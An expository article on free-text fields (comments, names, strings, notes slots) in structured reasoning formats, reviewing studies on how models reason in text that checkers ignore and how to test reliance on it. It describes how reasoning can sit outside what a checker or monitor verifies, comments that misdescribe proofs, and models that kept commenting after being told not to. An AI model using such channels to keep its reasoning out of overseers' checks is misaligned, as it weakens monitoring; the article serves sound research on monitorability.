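# Free-text fields as escape hatches in structured reasoning formats

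## What a checker reads and what the model reads

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Most current models answer a hard question by first writing a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that the model conditions on when producing its answer. Models write it chiefly because it improves their performance, as *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) notes. It also helps supervisors, since a person or a second model can read it before the first model acts. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) calls the chain of thought a "monitoring surface".

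Prose is hard to check, though. A step can be vague, incomplete, or fluent but wrong, and no simple program can tell. An overseer might therefore prefer the model to reason in a structured reasoning format, which fixes in advance the syntax of the intermediate steps and at least part of their meaning. Examples include Python code, logical formulas, formal proofs, and typed records in which each slot accepts only a certain kind of value. The program that reads the format is the checker, which can be a parser, an interpreter, a logic solver or a proof assistant. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) points out that such tools require a model's output to follow rules of both syntax and meaning.

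Human readers are a weak substitute for that. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reports an experiment in which programmers judged postconditions, which state what must hold after code runs. Natural-language comments, even good ones, did not significantly improve their accuracy. Under-specified comments raised their average confidence to 4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.99 with no comment. An overseer who relies on people reading explanations may therefore become more confident without becoming more accurate.

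Many programs request structured output from a model so that they can parse the reply, not to oversee the model. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes structured output as the default interface between models and other programs. Whatever their purpose, nearly all these formats include free-text fields, where the model may write anything and the checker accepts the text without examining its meaning.

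### A bus problem in Python

Take a small word problem. A school is taking 137 pupils and 9 teachers on a trip, and each bus seats 40. How many buses does it need? A model might answer with this program (the line numbers are only for reference):

```
1  from math import ceil
2  pupils = 137
3  teachers = 9
4  seats_per_bus = 40
5  # a part-filled bus still has to run, so round up
6  buses_needed = ceil((pupils + teachers) / seats_per_bus)
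7  record = {"answer": buses_needed,
8            "unit": "buses",
9            "notes": "teachers need seats too"}
```

Line 5 is a comment. The names `pupils`, `teachers`, `seats_per_bus` and `buses_needed` are identifiers, which the model chose. The word "buses" in line 8 is a string literal, quoted text that the program handles as data. Line 9 is a notes field, a slot in the record reserved for prose. (To Python it is just another string literal; the designer of the record gave it its purpose.)

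All four places can hold a lot of text. According to the Python documentation's *Lexical analysis*, the syntax ignores comments, names can be any length, and a string literal denotes a constant value. A model could rename `buses_needed` to `total_is_146_and_146_over_40_is_3_65_so_4` throughout, and the program would run as before.

Suppose the checker runs the program and compares the value under "answer" with 4. The program passes, and its formal part has done the arithmetic: change 137 to 177 and it returns 5. Now compare another program that the same checker accepts:

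```
1  # 137 pupils + 9 teachers = 146 people; 146 / 40 = 3.65;
2  # a part-filled bus still has to run, so 4 buses
3  record = {"answer": 4, "unit": "buses", "notes": ""}
```

Here all the reasoning is in the comment, and the code only returns a constant. The checker has verified that 4 equals 4, but it hasn't checked the addition, the division or the rounding. An overseer who wanted those steps in a checkable form has received them only as ordinary prose.

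The constant is easy to spot. The first program is harder to judge. Its code does compute the answer, but the decision to round up appears in a comment on line 5, one line before `ceil`. The finished program doesn't show whether the model would have written `ceil` without that comment or rounded down and answered 3.

### Why discarded text still matters

The difficulty comes from a mismatch between what the checker uses and what the model uses. Write *y* for a program and strip(*y*) for the same program without its comments. For the checker,

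verdict(*y*) = verdict(strip(*y*)).

(Python has one odd exception: a comment in the first two lines can declare the file's character encoding.) The model works differently. Banerjee and colleagues define a single step of generation as a function from any string over the model's vocabulary to the next token. That function takes the whole string as its input, comments included, so in general

next(*y*) ≠ next(strip(*y*)).

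Text that the checker throws away can therefore settle which formal step comes next.

In *Talking to Itself While Coding*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) placed comments written by a stronger model at the head of a weaker model's solution and let the weaker model continue. On one problem, about counting the strings a clumsy typist might have intended, the small model Qwen3-8B on its own multiplied some group counts together and failed. Given a comment explaining that the total is one plus a sum, it wrote the sum and passed. *Revisiting the Role of Natural Language Code Comments in Code Translation* (2026) reports a similar effect in translation from Python to Java. The model's translation of an uncommented program compiled but failed some tests, while its translation of the commented version passed them all, and three of the comment lines were enough. Both cases show that comments can steer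 code, but because another model wrote the comments, whether a given model relies on its own needs separate evidence.

Constrained decoding might look like a remedy. It blocks, at each step of generation, every token that would break a given grammar, and rescales the probabilities of the rest:

p(next token | text so far, grammar) ∝ p(next token | text so far) × [1 if the grammar allows the token, 0 if not].

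Constrained decoding against the full Python grammar ensures that every output parses, but the grammar allows any characters after a hash sign, so the model can still write free text in comments. Preventing this requires a narrower grammar without comments, and names and strings must be restricted too.

Training can also affect the comments a model writes. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a program scores only the final result of each attempt (tests passed, proof accepted, answer correct), and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The score ignores the comments, but the update normally covers every token the model wrote. A comment that tends to precede correct code therefore becomes more likely along with the code, whether or not a human can follow it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several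 reasons why reasoning text might become less informative, including that the same model writes both the reasoning and the output that earns the reward.

### Taking the text out

Removing a model's comments is the natural way to test whether it relies on them, but what the test shows depends heavily on when they are removed.

Deleting the comments from a finished program and running the checker again is the easiest procedure, but it doesn't show whether the model relied on them. The checker never used the comments, so its verdict cannot change, and the program that returns a bare 4 passes with or without its comment. The same is true of a Lean proof, though the fact that it still checks without its comments is easy to mistake for a finding.

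The masking test intervenes earlier: the experimenter prevents the model from writing a free-text field at all and measures the change in accuracy. In the bus problem, the model would reach line 6 without having written line 5, and the experimenter would count how often it still wrote `ceil`. A narrower grammar enforces the mask strictly, but constrained decoding can itself reduce accuracy, so both arms of the comparison should use it. A simpler way is to tell the model not to comment, as Pan and colleagues did with 14 models on 1,055 programming problems. Accuracy fell by 14.5 percentage points for Gemma-4-E4B-IT, 13.6 for GPT-5.4-Nano, 6.9 for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and 6.1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The other ten models showed no statistically significant change.

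The null results are somewhat doubtful because models don't always follow instructions. Two of the ten models, Qwen3-235B-A22B and MiMo-V2-Flash, still used about a quarter of their output tokens for comments, so we can't infer much from their steady scores about how they would do without any. The instruction also barred "any explanatory text", which is broader than comments, so removing comments may not be the only cause of the losses.

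Even a strict mask on comments can understate how much a model relies on them, because the model may reason elsewhere. It can still write a sentence-long variable name or fill a notes field. If it has a thinking mode, in which it writes a free-form chain of thought before its visible output, it may have solved the problem before writing any code. The experimenter has to block these outlets too, or at least check whether the model uses them more. Even then, a small drop in performance shows only that the model can do without comments, not that it made no use of them when it had them.

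Another procedure lets the model write its comments, deletes them along the way and has the model continue from what remains. Deleting each comment the moment it ends is nearly the same as masking, because the model is back where it was before the comment and will either start another one or write the code that a mask would have produced. Deleting later measures something different. Suppose line 5, a comment, is deleted only after the model has written line 6. By then `ceil` is already in the program, so the deletion does no harm, though the masking test could show a large loss on the same problem. Late deletion thus measures whether *later* steps still need the comment, for instance because it holds an intermediate result that appears nowhere in the code.

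After a late deletion, information from the deleted comment can survive in the model's stored internal states unless the experimenter recomputes them. Models usually store these states for the tokens they have already processed, and the states for line 6 formed while line 5 was still in the context. In *Reading Between the Dots*, for example, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) inserted the stored states of 100 meaningless dots from one arithmetic problem into another, and the model then gave the first problem's answer 13% of the time.

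Names require a variant of the test, since a program cannot run without any. The renaming test replaces meaningful identifiers with arbitrary ones, such as `v1` and `v2`, and measures the change in accuracy. Here too, the arbitrary names must be in place while the model is writing, because consistently renaming identifiers in a finished program does not change its result.

### Equal-length filler

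Masking the comments can lower accuracy for at least two reasons. The model loses what the comments meant, and it also loses the tokens themselves. Each additional token gives a model another round of internal computation before it must commit to an answer, which might help even if the token is meaningless. The control replaces the comments with an equal number of filler tokens, such as dots. Accuracy with filler minus accuracy with the field masked estimates the benefit of the extra computation. Accuracy with real comments minus accuracy with filler estimates the benefit of the content.

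*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) replaced ordinary chains of thought with strings of dots, up to the length of the longest of 100 sampled chains. According to Brauer and colleagues, it found no benefit from the dots. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) then showed that filler can match a chain of thought on certain tasks, though its small models needed special training to use it. By 2026 the null result no longer held for large models. Brauer and colleagues found that, without special training, filler raised DeepSeek V3's score from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations, but only from 21% to 24% on sums of two recalled facts. The benefit of the extra tokens varies so much by task that it isn't safe to assume it is zero, or that it will be the same on another benchmark.

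The choice of filler also affects the results. In Brauer and colleagues' tests, dots, counting and the alphabet all helped about equally, while scrambled sequences helped less. When Pan and colleagues filled comment lines with random text of matched length, their four small models scored an average of 17.9 points lower than with no inserted text. If filler disrupts the model, comparing it with real comments overstates the value of the comments' content.

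As a stricter control, Pan and colleagues had a model falsify one step in each correct comment block, leaving the length, tone and most of the wording unchanged. Qwen3-8B solved 53.6% of the problems with no inserted comment, 70.8% with the correct one and 48.2% with the falsified one. Extra computation cannot explain the difference between the correct and falsified comments, since both allowed about the same amount of it.

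In a hypothetical example, a model solves 70% of a set of problems when it may write comments, 58% when the experimenter masks them, and 60% when the experimenter replaces them with filler of equal length. Masking lowers the score by 12 percentage points. If the filler is harmless and the two effects add up, 2 of those points are due to the extra tokens and 10 to the content of the comments.

### How many problems the reading needs

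Whether the difference between those invented figures is meaningful depends on how many problems were tested. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) gives the standard formulas. If the two conditions are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference.

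With 100 problems, the 12-point loss has an interval of about ±13 points, so the data are compatible with no loss. With 1,000 problems, the interval narrows to about ±4 points, and the model clearly does worse without comments. The 2-point gain from filler also has an interval of about ±4 points at that size, so it could still be zero. By this method, it would take about 4,650 problems to exclude zero.

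Pairing the results by problem makes the confidence interval much narrower. Since the model attempts the same problems in every condition, the experimenter can calculate the difference in score on each problem and divide the standard deviation of those differences by √N, where N is the number of problems, to get the standard error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this where practical, because hard problems tend to be hard in both conditions and that shared variation cancels out. Suppose that, of 1,000 problems, the model solves 50 with filler that it failed under masking and fails 30 that it had solved. The gain is still 2 points, but the interval shrinks to about ±1.7 and barely excludes zero.

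Pan and colleagues paired their comparisons, and over 1,055 problems their 95% intervals had a median width of 4.4 points, or roughly ±2.2. An experiment of that size would easily detect the invented 12-point loss but could well miss the 2 points due to filler.

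## Comments in machine-checked proofs

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Lean and Isabelle are two of the best known. In Lean, the claim that the school trip needs four buses could look like this:

```
1  theorem four_buses : 3 * 40 < 137 + 9 ∧ 137 + 9 ≤ 4 * 40 := by
2    -- 146 people: three buses hold 120, four hold 160
3    norm_num
```

Line 1 states the theorem that three buses hold too few people and four hold enough. Line 3 is a tactic, a command that either proves the current goal or replaces it with simpler ones. This tactic, `norm_num`, proves the goal by doing the arithmetic. A longer proof applies one tactic after another until no goals remain. The proof assistant recognises a theorem only after its core program, the kernel, has checked it, according to *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (Jiang, Welleck and colleagues, 2022).

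Line 2 is a comment. Lean discards it before the kernel runs, and Isabelle does the same with its own comments.

The Python program that returned a bare 4 passed its check with all its reasoning in a comment. A Lean proof can't pass that way, because the kernel needs the whole logical argument outside the comments. (Both assistants let an author skip a step with the keyword `sorry`, so Jiang and colleagues counted any proof containing it as a failure.) An overseer who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can therefore ignore the comments. But the checked part doesn't record how the model found the proof, so any plan the model wrote down is in the comments. Line 3, for example, would be the same whether the model had worked out the totals first or had simply tried `norm_num` because it often works.

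### Informal proofs copied into formal sketches

Jiang and colleagues used comments deliberately. In their method, a person or a language model first drafts an informal proof. Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, then turns the draft into an Isabelle sketch that lists intermediate claims without their proofs. Finally, an automated prover tries to prove each claim.

Codex learned the format from three worked examples in its prompt, in which the researchers had copied each step of the informal proof into a comment directly above the matching Isabelle line. One example proves that 10*a* ≤ 28*a*² + 1 for every real number *a*. A comment there expands (*a* − 5/28)² in ordinary notation, and the next line states the same equation in Isabelle's syntax. Codex then wrote similar comments in its own sketches.

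To see whether the comments helped, Jiang and colleagues deleted them from the worked examples and reran the experiment with human-written informal proofs. They used miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 formal problems, mostly from high-school competitions, split evenly into validation and test sets. Without the comments, the success rate fell from 42.6% to 37.7% on the validation set and from 39.3% to 36.5% on the test set, reducing the total number of solved problems from 200 to 181.

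A third condition also removed the informal proofs, and the method still solved 178 problems. So including an informal proof in the prompt added only three problems, while copying its steps next to the code added another 19. The comments seem to have helped Codex match each informal step to a formal one. They gave it little new information, since the same text appeared earlier in the prompt.

The evidence is weak, though. If we treat the two conditions as independent, the 95% interval around the 3.9-point difference is about ±6 points, so it includes zero. A comparison paired by problem might be more decisive. The deletion also changed only the examples, so Codex could still write comments.

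### Comments as a trained chain of thought

DeepSeek trained a prover to reason in comments. Xin, Ren and colleagues (2024) report in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* that models write out detailed deductions when they solve a problem in prose, but in Lean they tend to call a few powerful tactics and rely on brute force. These tactics hide their internal workings, which leaves the model little to build on.

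To fix this, they had a much larger model annotate existing Lean proofs. It put a complete natural-language solution in a comment at the top of each proof and explained each step in comments before individual tactics. They then fine-tuned the prover on the annotated proofs. The prover has two prompts, one for proofs with comments of this kind and one for plain code, and the reinforcement learning that followed used both. A proof received a reward of 1 if Lean verified it and 0 otherwise, regardless of its comments.

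The gain from the comments was small. On the miniF2F test set, with 128 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 51.6% of the problems with comments and 50.5% without, a difference of fewer than three problems out of 244. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, the rates were 18.2% and 17.5%; before reinforcement learning, both had been 15.9%. Xin and colleagues conclude that natural-language reasoning significantly improves how the model plans its proofs, but these figures support that conclusion only weakly.

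In *FormalMATH*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on 425 problems from their own benchmark, with up to 3,200 attempts at each. They added a third mode in which the model also received a natural-language solution.

| Mode | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Comments and an added solution | 49.2% | 51.2% |
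| Plain code | 47.0% | 49.8% |

The order is the same in both columns, but after reinforcement learning the gap between comments and plain code is only 1.9 points, or about eight problems. The gap may be even smaller, since another table in the same work gives 50.35% for the plain mode. Yu and colleagues also chose the 425 problems so that the reinforcement-trained model could solve about half of them in a limited number of attempts, which keeps its score near 50% by design. If they used the plain prompt for this selection, as they did for their main tests, the selection would also have favoured the plain mode.

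Neither comparison is strictly a masking test. The plain-code prompt elicits a style the model had practised, so the small loss reflects the effect of omitting comments only for a model trained to work without them. Masking the comments of a model that always writes them could cause a larger loss. Some "plain" proofs may also have contained comments.

DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 also used comments to pass information from the checker back to the model. When Lean finds an error in a proof, the search program discards the proof from that point on and adds a comment containing the tactic state, which is Lean's list of what is known and what is still to prove. The model then continues from there. Lean ignores this comment on the next check, even though Lean produced its contents. Removing every comment from the model's context would therefore remove reliable feedback along with the model's own prose.

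### Comments that don't match the proof

Once Lean has verified a proof, a reader may be inclined to trust the comments in it too. Several findings count against this.

Jiang and colleagues examined 50 informal proofs by Minerva, a Google model trained on mathematical text, each of which had led to a verified formal proof. Twenty-one of the informal proofs were flawed, and five of those only restated the conclusion. In 13 of the 21 cases, the automated prover found a proof largely by itself. In the other eight, Codex skipped the flawed step or corrected it. A reader who took these flawed informal proofs as explanations of the formal ones would have been misled.

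A prover's comments can also describe a strategy that its proof doesn't follow. *Ineq-Comp* (Zhao, Geng et al., 2025) tested provers on inequalities that follow from standard results such as the AM–GM inequality, which says that the average of non-negative numbers is at least their geometric mean. The provers often named the right result in comments and preliminary drafts, but many then left it out of the Lean code and called `nlinarith`, usually with hints that certain squares are non-negative. This tactic tries to combine known inequalities into a proof. Only one prover, a 7-billion-parameter version of Kimina, applied the classical inequalities directly. An overseer therefore can't assume that a proof uses AM–GM just because a comment above it names the inequality.

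A comment that misdescribes the code may still have influenced it. Yu and colleagues show three attempts by DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 to prove that no integers *x* and *y* satisfy *x*³ + *y*⁴ = 7. In the mode with comments, the model wrote a comment proposing to work modulo 13. It then listed the possible remainders of *x*³ and *y*⁴, and Lean ruled out every combination. The plain attempt failed early, after the model claimed that *x*³ is never negative.

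The attempt with an added solution worked modulo 7 and also failed. Its outline can't work, because 3³ + 1⁴ = 28, and 28 and 7 are both divisible by 7, so remainders modulo 7 cannot exclude a solution. Yu and colleagues describe the outline as correct at a high level and attribute the failure to intermediate facts missing from the Lean code. However, the bad plan appears to have made the formal steps fail, much as falsified comments lowered scores in Pan and colleagues' programming experiment. A single set of attempts can't establish the cause, but this effect would be expected if the model relies on its comments.

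### Comments in the mode for bare proofs

In all these cases someone had asked for the comments. DeepSeek's next prover wrote them without being asked.

In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained two models, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters, each with two modes. In the chain-of-thought mode, the model writes a proof plan in prose and then the Lean proof. Early in training, an extra reward discouraged it from leaving planned lemmas out of the final proof. The other mode is meant to produce concise Lean code with no explicit intermediate reasoning, because shorter outputs make it faster to collect large numbers of proofs.

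Ren and colleagues found that even in this plain mode, the 671B model "often inserts brief natural language comments within the proof code", which they thought resembled implicit reasoning steps. They noticed the comments while investigating why the larger model's plain outputs were longer, averaging 761.8 tokens compared with 442.6 for the 7B model. The table gives the average lengths on the miniF2F test set and the share of problems for which at least one attempt produced a verified proof.

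| | 7B, plain | 7B, chain of thought | 671B, plain | 671B, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average output (tokens) | 442.6 | 4,488.5 | 761.8 | 6,751.9 |
| Solved with 1 attempt | 55.5% | 58.6% | 59.5% | 61.9% |
| Solved with 32 attempts | 68.0% | 75.6% | 73.8% | 82.4% |
| Solved with 1,024 attempts | 73.2% | 79.9% | 76.7% | 86.6% |
| Solved with 8,192 attempts | 75.0% | 82.0% | 78.3% | 88.9% |

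If the larger model's comments replaced much of a chain of thought, we might expect it to lose less than the smaller model when it switches to the plain mode. With one attempt it loses slightly less (2.4 points against 3.1), but that difference is within the variation between runs. With 32 attempts it loses more (8.6 against 7.6), and with 8,192 the gap widens (10.6 against 7.0). The pass rates are therefore little evidence that the comments replace the longer reasoning. They don't rule out a smaller benefit, especially since the larger model may make better use of a full chain of thought and so have more to lose.

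The appendix to the work prints a plain-mode attempt at a problem from the 1963 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for a proof that

cos(π/7) − cos(2π/7) + cos(3π/7) = 1/2.

The output is roughly a hundred lines long and contains ten comments, about 100 words in all. Some fit the code well. "Use the triple angle identity for cosine" stands above a statement of that identity, and the model then calls the library lemma for it. But the identity had already appeared in full earlier in the code, so the comment can have added at most the identity's name. Another comment mentions "the quadratic equation", but the equation that follows is a cubic. One sentence, about using the polynomial equation to find the sum of cosines, appears four times, the last three close to the end.

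These comments read more like headings than working. They contain no calculation or result that is missing from the code. They could still matter, because a phrase such as "triple angle identity" might have made the model more likely to produce the right lemma next, but the printed proof doesn't show whether it did. The comments are a small part of this attempt, and the code has padding of its own, including several lines stating that a quantity equals itself, so the average difference of 319 tokens between the two models' outputs may be mostly longer code.

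We also can't attribute the difference to size alone, because the models' earlier training differed too. The 671B model started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a general-purpose model, and the 7B model started from the base version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5.

### How training keeps the comments

Ren and colleagues trained the plain mode by expert iteration. In each round, the current best model attempted problems that earlier rounds had left unsolved. Lean checked the attempts, and the successful proofs were added to the data used to fine-tune the next model.

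A commented proof that verifies goes into the training data with its comments, and the next model learns to imitate them along with the code. The procedure Ren and colleagues describe has no step that removes or penalises comments.

The filter can even make comments more common. Suppose that commented attempts verify at a rate *p*₁ and uncommented ones at a rate *p*₀. Then

odds of a comment among kept proofs = odds of a comment among attempts × (*p*₁ / *p*₀).

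Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model comments in 20% of its attempts, and that 12% of these verify compared with 10% of the rest. About 23% of the verified proofs kept for training then have comments. If each new model reproduces the mix it trained on and the two rates stay the same, the share reaches about 61% after ten rounds. The share grows whenever attempts with comments verify more often, even if the comments don't cause the difference. For example, the model might comment more on the kinds of problem it usually solves. If it commented mainly on problems it rarely solves, the same filter would make comments rarer, whether or not they helped.

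Expert iteration explains how comments could persist, but not where they came from. The model may have learned to write them from the commented code in its original training data. The procedure also largely follows that of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, in which another model added comments to the proofs between rounds. And the two modes share one set of weights, so training the model to reason before a proof in one mode may have led it to reason in the other, which is meant to omit that reasoning.

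### What a masking test would need

Ren and colleagues did not mask the comments, and they gave no count to support the word "often". The claim that the comments act as reasoning therefore rests on how the comments read.

The test would be fairly easy to run in Lean, where every comment opens with `--` or `/-`. Constrained decoding could block both sequences while the 671B model writes in its plain mode. The comment in the prompt that states the problem informally above the theorem should stay in both conditions, because the model didn't write it. Getting a large enough sample would be harder. With one attempt at each of the 244 test problems and a success rate near 60%, an unpaired comparison has a 95% interval of about ±9 points, far wider than the gains DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 got from its comments. The experimenter would need to pair the results by problem and make many attempts at each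 one.

A developer could also strip the comments from verified proofs before each round of fine-tuning. This would take almost no effort and, unlike the masking test, would show how well a model can do if it never gets into the habit of writing them. The nearest evidence comes from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, which was trained to write proofs both with and without comments and solved 0 to 3.6 percentage points fewer problems without them. It is unknown whether a model a hundred times larger would lose as little.

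Both procedures leave the rest of the proof unchanged, and a Lean proof has other places for text that doesn't affect its validity. The model can still choose the names of its hypotheses and lemmas. It can also write lines like the one in the cosine proof stating that cos(2π/7) equals cos(2π/7). The kernel verifies that line, but the proof would be valid without it.

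## Comments and text strings in programs and tool calls

Unlike a Lean proof, a program that answers a question can pass its check without doing any of the work in code, as with the bare 4 in the bus problem. Models that answer questions by writing code are therefore freer than provers to reason in free text, which they can put in text strings as well as comments.

### Comments that hold a second answer

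A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, for example that the film *Two Mafiosi Against Goldfinger* has the screenwriter Dino Verde. To answer questions from such graphs, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *KG2Code*, convert the relevant facts into Python code that builds a searchable graph. A model then completes a function that searches it, alternating between comments and code. Asked how many of the film's screenwriters died in Rome, it would begin roughly like this:

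```
1  # Step 1: find the screenwriters of the film
2  writers = []
3  for u, v, data in graph.edges(data=True):
4      if u == movie and data.get("relation") == "screenwriter":
5          writers.append(v)
6  # writers: ["Dino Verde", "Sandro Continenza"]
```

Line 1 is a plan, and lines 2 to 5 carry it out. The model writes line 6, which looks like a printout of the result, before any code has run. It uses the facts in its prompt to predict what the loop will find. By the end of the function, it has also predicted the final answer in a comment such as `# length: 2`.

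Each function therefore contains two answers. Wu and colleagues call the code's return value the hard answer and the answer in the last comment the soft answer. Their system uses the soft answer only if the code fails. They tested it on 4,932 questions from LC-QuAD 2.0, a benchmark of complex questions about knowledge graphs, using a model built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The code gave no answer to 17.6% of the questions, but the whole system left only 1.7% unanswered, so the comments supplied the final answer to about 16% of the questions.

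The researchers also trained one version of the model without comments and another without code. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of returned answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the model returned.

| Training | Answer taken from | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Comments and code | Code, with comments as fallback | 79.26 |
| Comments and code | Code only | 68.58 |
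| Comments and code | Comments only | 76.13 |
| Code without comments | Code only | 64.41 |
| Comments without code | Comments only | 73.21 |

The model scores 14.9 points lower without the comments and 6.1 points lower without the code, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the comments play a critical role in guiding the model to correct code. But a model without comments also has no soft answer to fall back on. Removing that fallback from the full model lowers its score by 10.7 points, which leaves 4.2 points for the effect of the comments on the code. When only soft answers are compared, removing the code lowers the score by 2.9 points.

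With this many questions, an unpaired comparison has a 95% interval of about ±2 points, so both of the smaller losses are probably real. The difference between them is too small to rank comments above code. Each version is a separately trained model, and the intervals don't include variation between training runs.

The version without comments never learned to write them, so this is not a masking test either. Wu and colleagues ran no filler control, so some of the 4.2 points may also come from shorter outputs. The comments seem to be a large part of the text. On another benchmark, the full model averaged 157 tokens per question, while a model trained to write only the comments and an answer line, as ordinary prose, averaged 90.

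The prose model read the facts as a plain list, reasoned without any code, and scored 76.04 on LC-QuAD 2.0, about three points below the full system. Most of the accuracy was therefore achievable with text that no interpreter could check. But when the code ran, its answers were better than those in the comments, especially for questions with several correct answers, where the comments tended to omit some.

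### Models told to reason only in comments

Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Chains*, tested comments and code separately without training any models. They instructed GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 to reason only in code, only in comments, in both, or not at all, and compared the results with an ordinary chain of thought. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from AIME and HMMT, two difficult high-school math competitions.

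When the models could write as much as they liked, comments alone matched or beat an ordinary chain of thought for most combinations of model and benchmark. Gemini solved every GSM8K problem with comments and 89% with a chain of thought. This would be expected if starting each line with a hash sign makes little difference to how a model reasons. Without any reasoning, Gemini still solved 50% of the HMMT problems, but GPT-5.1, DeepSeek and Grok solved only 3 to 10%, so these three depended on the intermediate text for nearly all of their success.

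Gemini may be able to solve half of HMMT in a single step, or it may have reasoned despite the instruction not to. Su and colleagues enforced the conditions only through system prompts, and another of their results makes the second explanation plausible. On AIME problems, they measured how many tokens each model normally used in each condition, then capped it at 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of that number. Gemini still scored 67% in the no-reasoning condition with a 10% cap. An AIME answer is a whole number below 1,000 and takes only a few tokens, so 10% of its length would be less than one token. Either the cap did not apply to this condition, or the outputs normally contained much more than an answer.

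The caps also produced the largest difference between comments and code. At 30% of its usual budget, Gemini solved none of the problems with comments alone and 43% with code alone; at 50%, it solved none and 47%. Su and colleagues suggest that code keeps its meaning better when cut short, because even half a loop conveys repetition. But they took the answers in this condition from program output, and a half-finished program usually doesn't run. The successes were probably programs short enough to finish under the cap. A solution in comments tends to reach its answer in the last line, so it loses the answer when cut.

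That would also account for a result they find paradoxical, that DeepSeek solved 53% of the problems with no reasoning but 17% with a chain of thought cut to half its length. Each cap was a percentage of that condition's usual length, so a 30% cap could allow quite different numbers of tokens in different conditions. The result doesn't establish that code needs fewer tokens than comments.

### Why mixing comments and code never came first

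In *Broken Chains*, the condition that allowed both comments and code never had the best score. With a 30% budget, Grok solved 90% of the AIME problems with code alone, 90% with comments alone and 80% with both. Su and colleagues think switching between the two wastes tokens, since the model has to summarise its code in words and then turn the words back into code. In *KG2Code*, however, using comments and code together beat using either alone.

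Most of this conflict disappears when the scoring is the same. In the conditions that used code, Su and colleagues took the answer from the program's output, so a correct answer in a comment beside a broken program presumably received no credit. Applying that rule to the KG2Code model removes its fallback and lowers its score from 79.26 to 68.58, below the 73.21 scored by the version trained to write only comments. Under the stricter rule, mixing code and comments comes second in *KG2Code* too, behind comments alone and ahead of code alone.

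The AIME benchmark also appears to have only 30 problems, since every score Su and colleagues report is a multiple of one thirtieth, to the nearest percentage point. Grok's 90% and 80% would then be 27 and 24 problems solved, and the 95% interval around the difference is about ±18 points, so chance could explain it. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the whole pattern. If code, comments and the mixture were equally good, the mixture should have come first in about five of the 16 comparisons (four models at four caps). But all 16 reuse the same problems, and in several of them most scores were close to zero, so they are weaker evidence than 16 independent tests.

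Enforcing the conditions only through prompts further blurs the difference between them. In Pan and colleagues' programming experiment, two models kept commenting heavily after being told to stop, so the programs in the code-only condition here may also have had comments. The mixed condition allowed comments but didn't require them. If the two sets of programs were very similar, comparing them gives little evidence about what comments contribute.

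Mixing may still hurt performance in a model that has not practised it. Wu and colleagues trained their model on more than 200,000 examples of the alternating format and kept only examples in which the code and the comments both gave the correct answer. The models in *Broken Chains* had to follow an unfamiliar instruction, sometimes with a tenth of their usual tokens. An experiment could separate these explanations better than either study does by blocking comments in the KG2Code model during generation and scoring only what the code returned.

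### Programs that only print an answer

An experimenter who removes comments from the grammar still leaves string literals. The bus problem from the beginning has this solution, which contains no comments:

```
1  print("137 pupils and 9 teachers make 146 people.")
2  print("Three buses hold 120 and four hold 160.")
3  print(4)
```

The model works through the problem in lines 1 and 2 before it reaches line 3, just as it would in a comment. A tool that strips comments would not change this program. Many systems also return a program's output to the model, which puts the reasoning in its context twice.

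Al-Khalili, Howell and Klakow (2025), in *Evaluating Grounded Reasoning by Code-Assisted LLMs for Mathematics*, sorted the Python solutions of five models into six classes. One class, "No Logic", covers programs that return a result without generating the steps to it in code, including programs whose steps appear only in comments. On ASDiv, a set of elementary word problems, 16% of the programs by StarCoder2, an open code model, fell into this class. On the harder MATH500 problems, the number of such programs roughly doubled for all three models tested.

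Programs by StarCoder2 and Qwen2.5 often returned an answer immediately. GPT-4o-mini often solved the problem in comments, although Al-Khalili and colleagues had chosen its prompt partly because that prompt led to less natural language.

These programs can't be identified by low accuracy. The table shows accuracy on MATH500 for programs without logic and for two of the other classes.

| Model | No logic in code | Calls to maths libraries | Basic operations |
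|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.8% | 56.5% | 59.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 62.5% | 48.6% | 54.2% |
| StarCoder2 | 46.1% | 10% | 17.1% |

Al-Khalili and colleagues attribute such results to memorised answers. For GPT-4o-mini, the working it wrote in comments explains them at least as well. The models may also have skipped the code mainly on problems they found easy, which would raise the first column's score without any memorising.

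The counts are approximate. A small classifier assigned the classes from features of each program's syntax tree, and it agreed with human labels 81% of the time. Python's syntax tree leaves out comments, so the classifier could not distinguish a program with a full solution in its comments from one with no reasoning. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the rates may differ for newer ones.

Some programs fall between a full computation and a bare constant because they compute only the last step. In one example from the annotation guide, the task is to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers that add up to 12, one of them twice the other. The program sets `x = 4` and `y = 8` and calls a library function on them. The function does compute the divisor, but the model had already solved the equations outside the code, and the number 12 appears nowhere in the program. A checker could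 look for quantities in the question that never enter the computation. It could test the remaining quantities by changing them and seeing whether the output changes.

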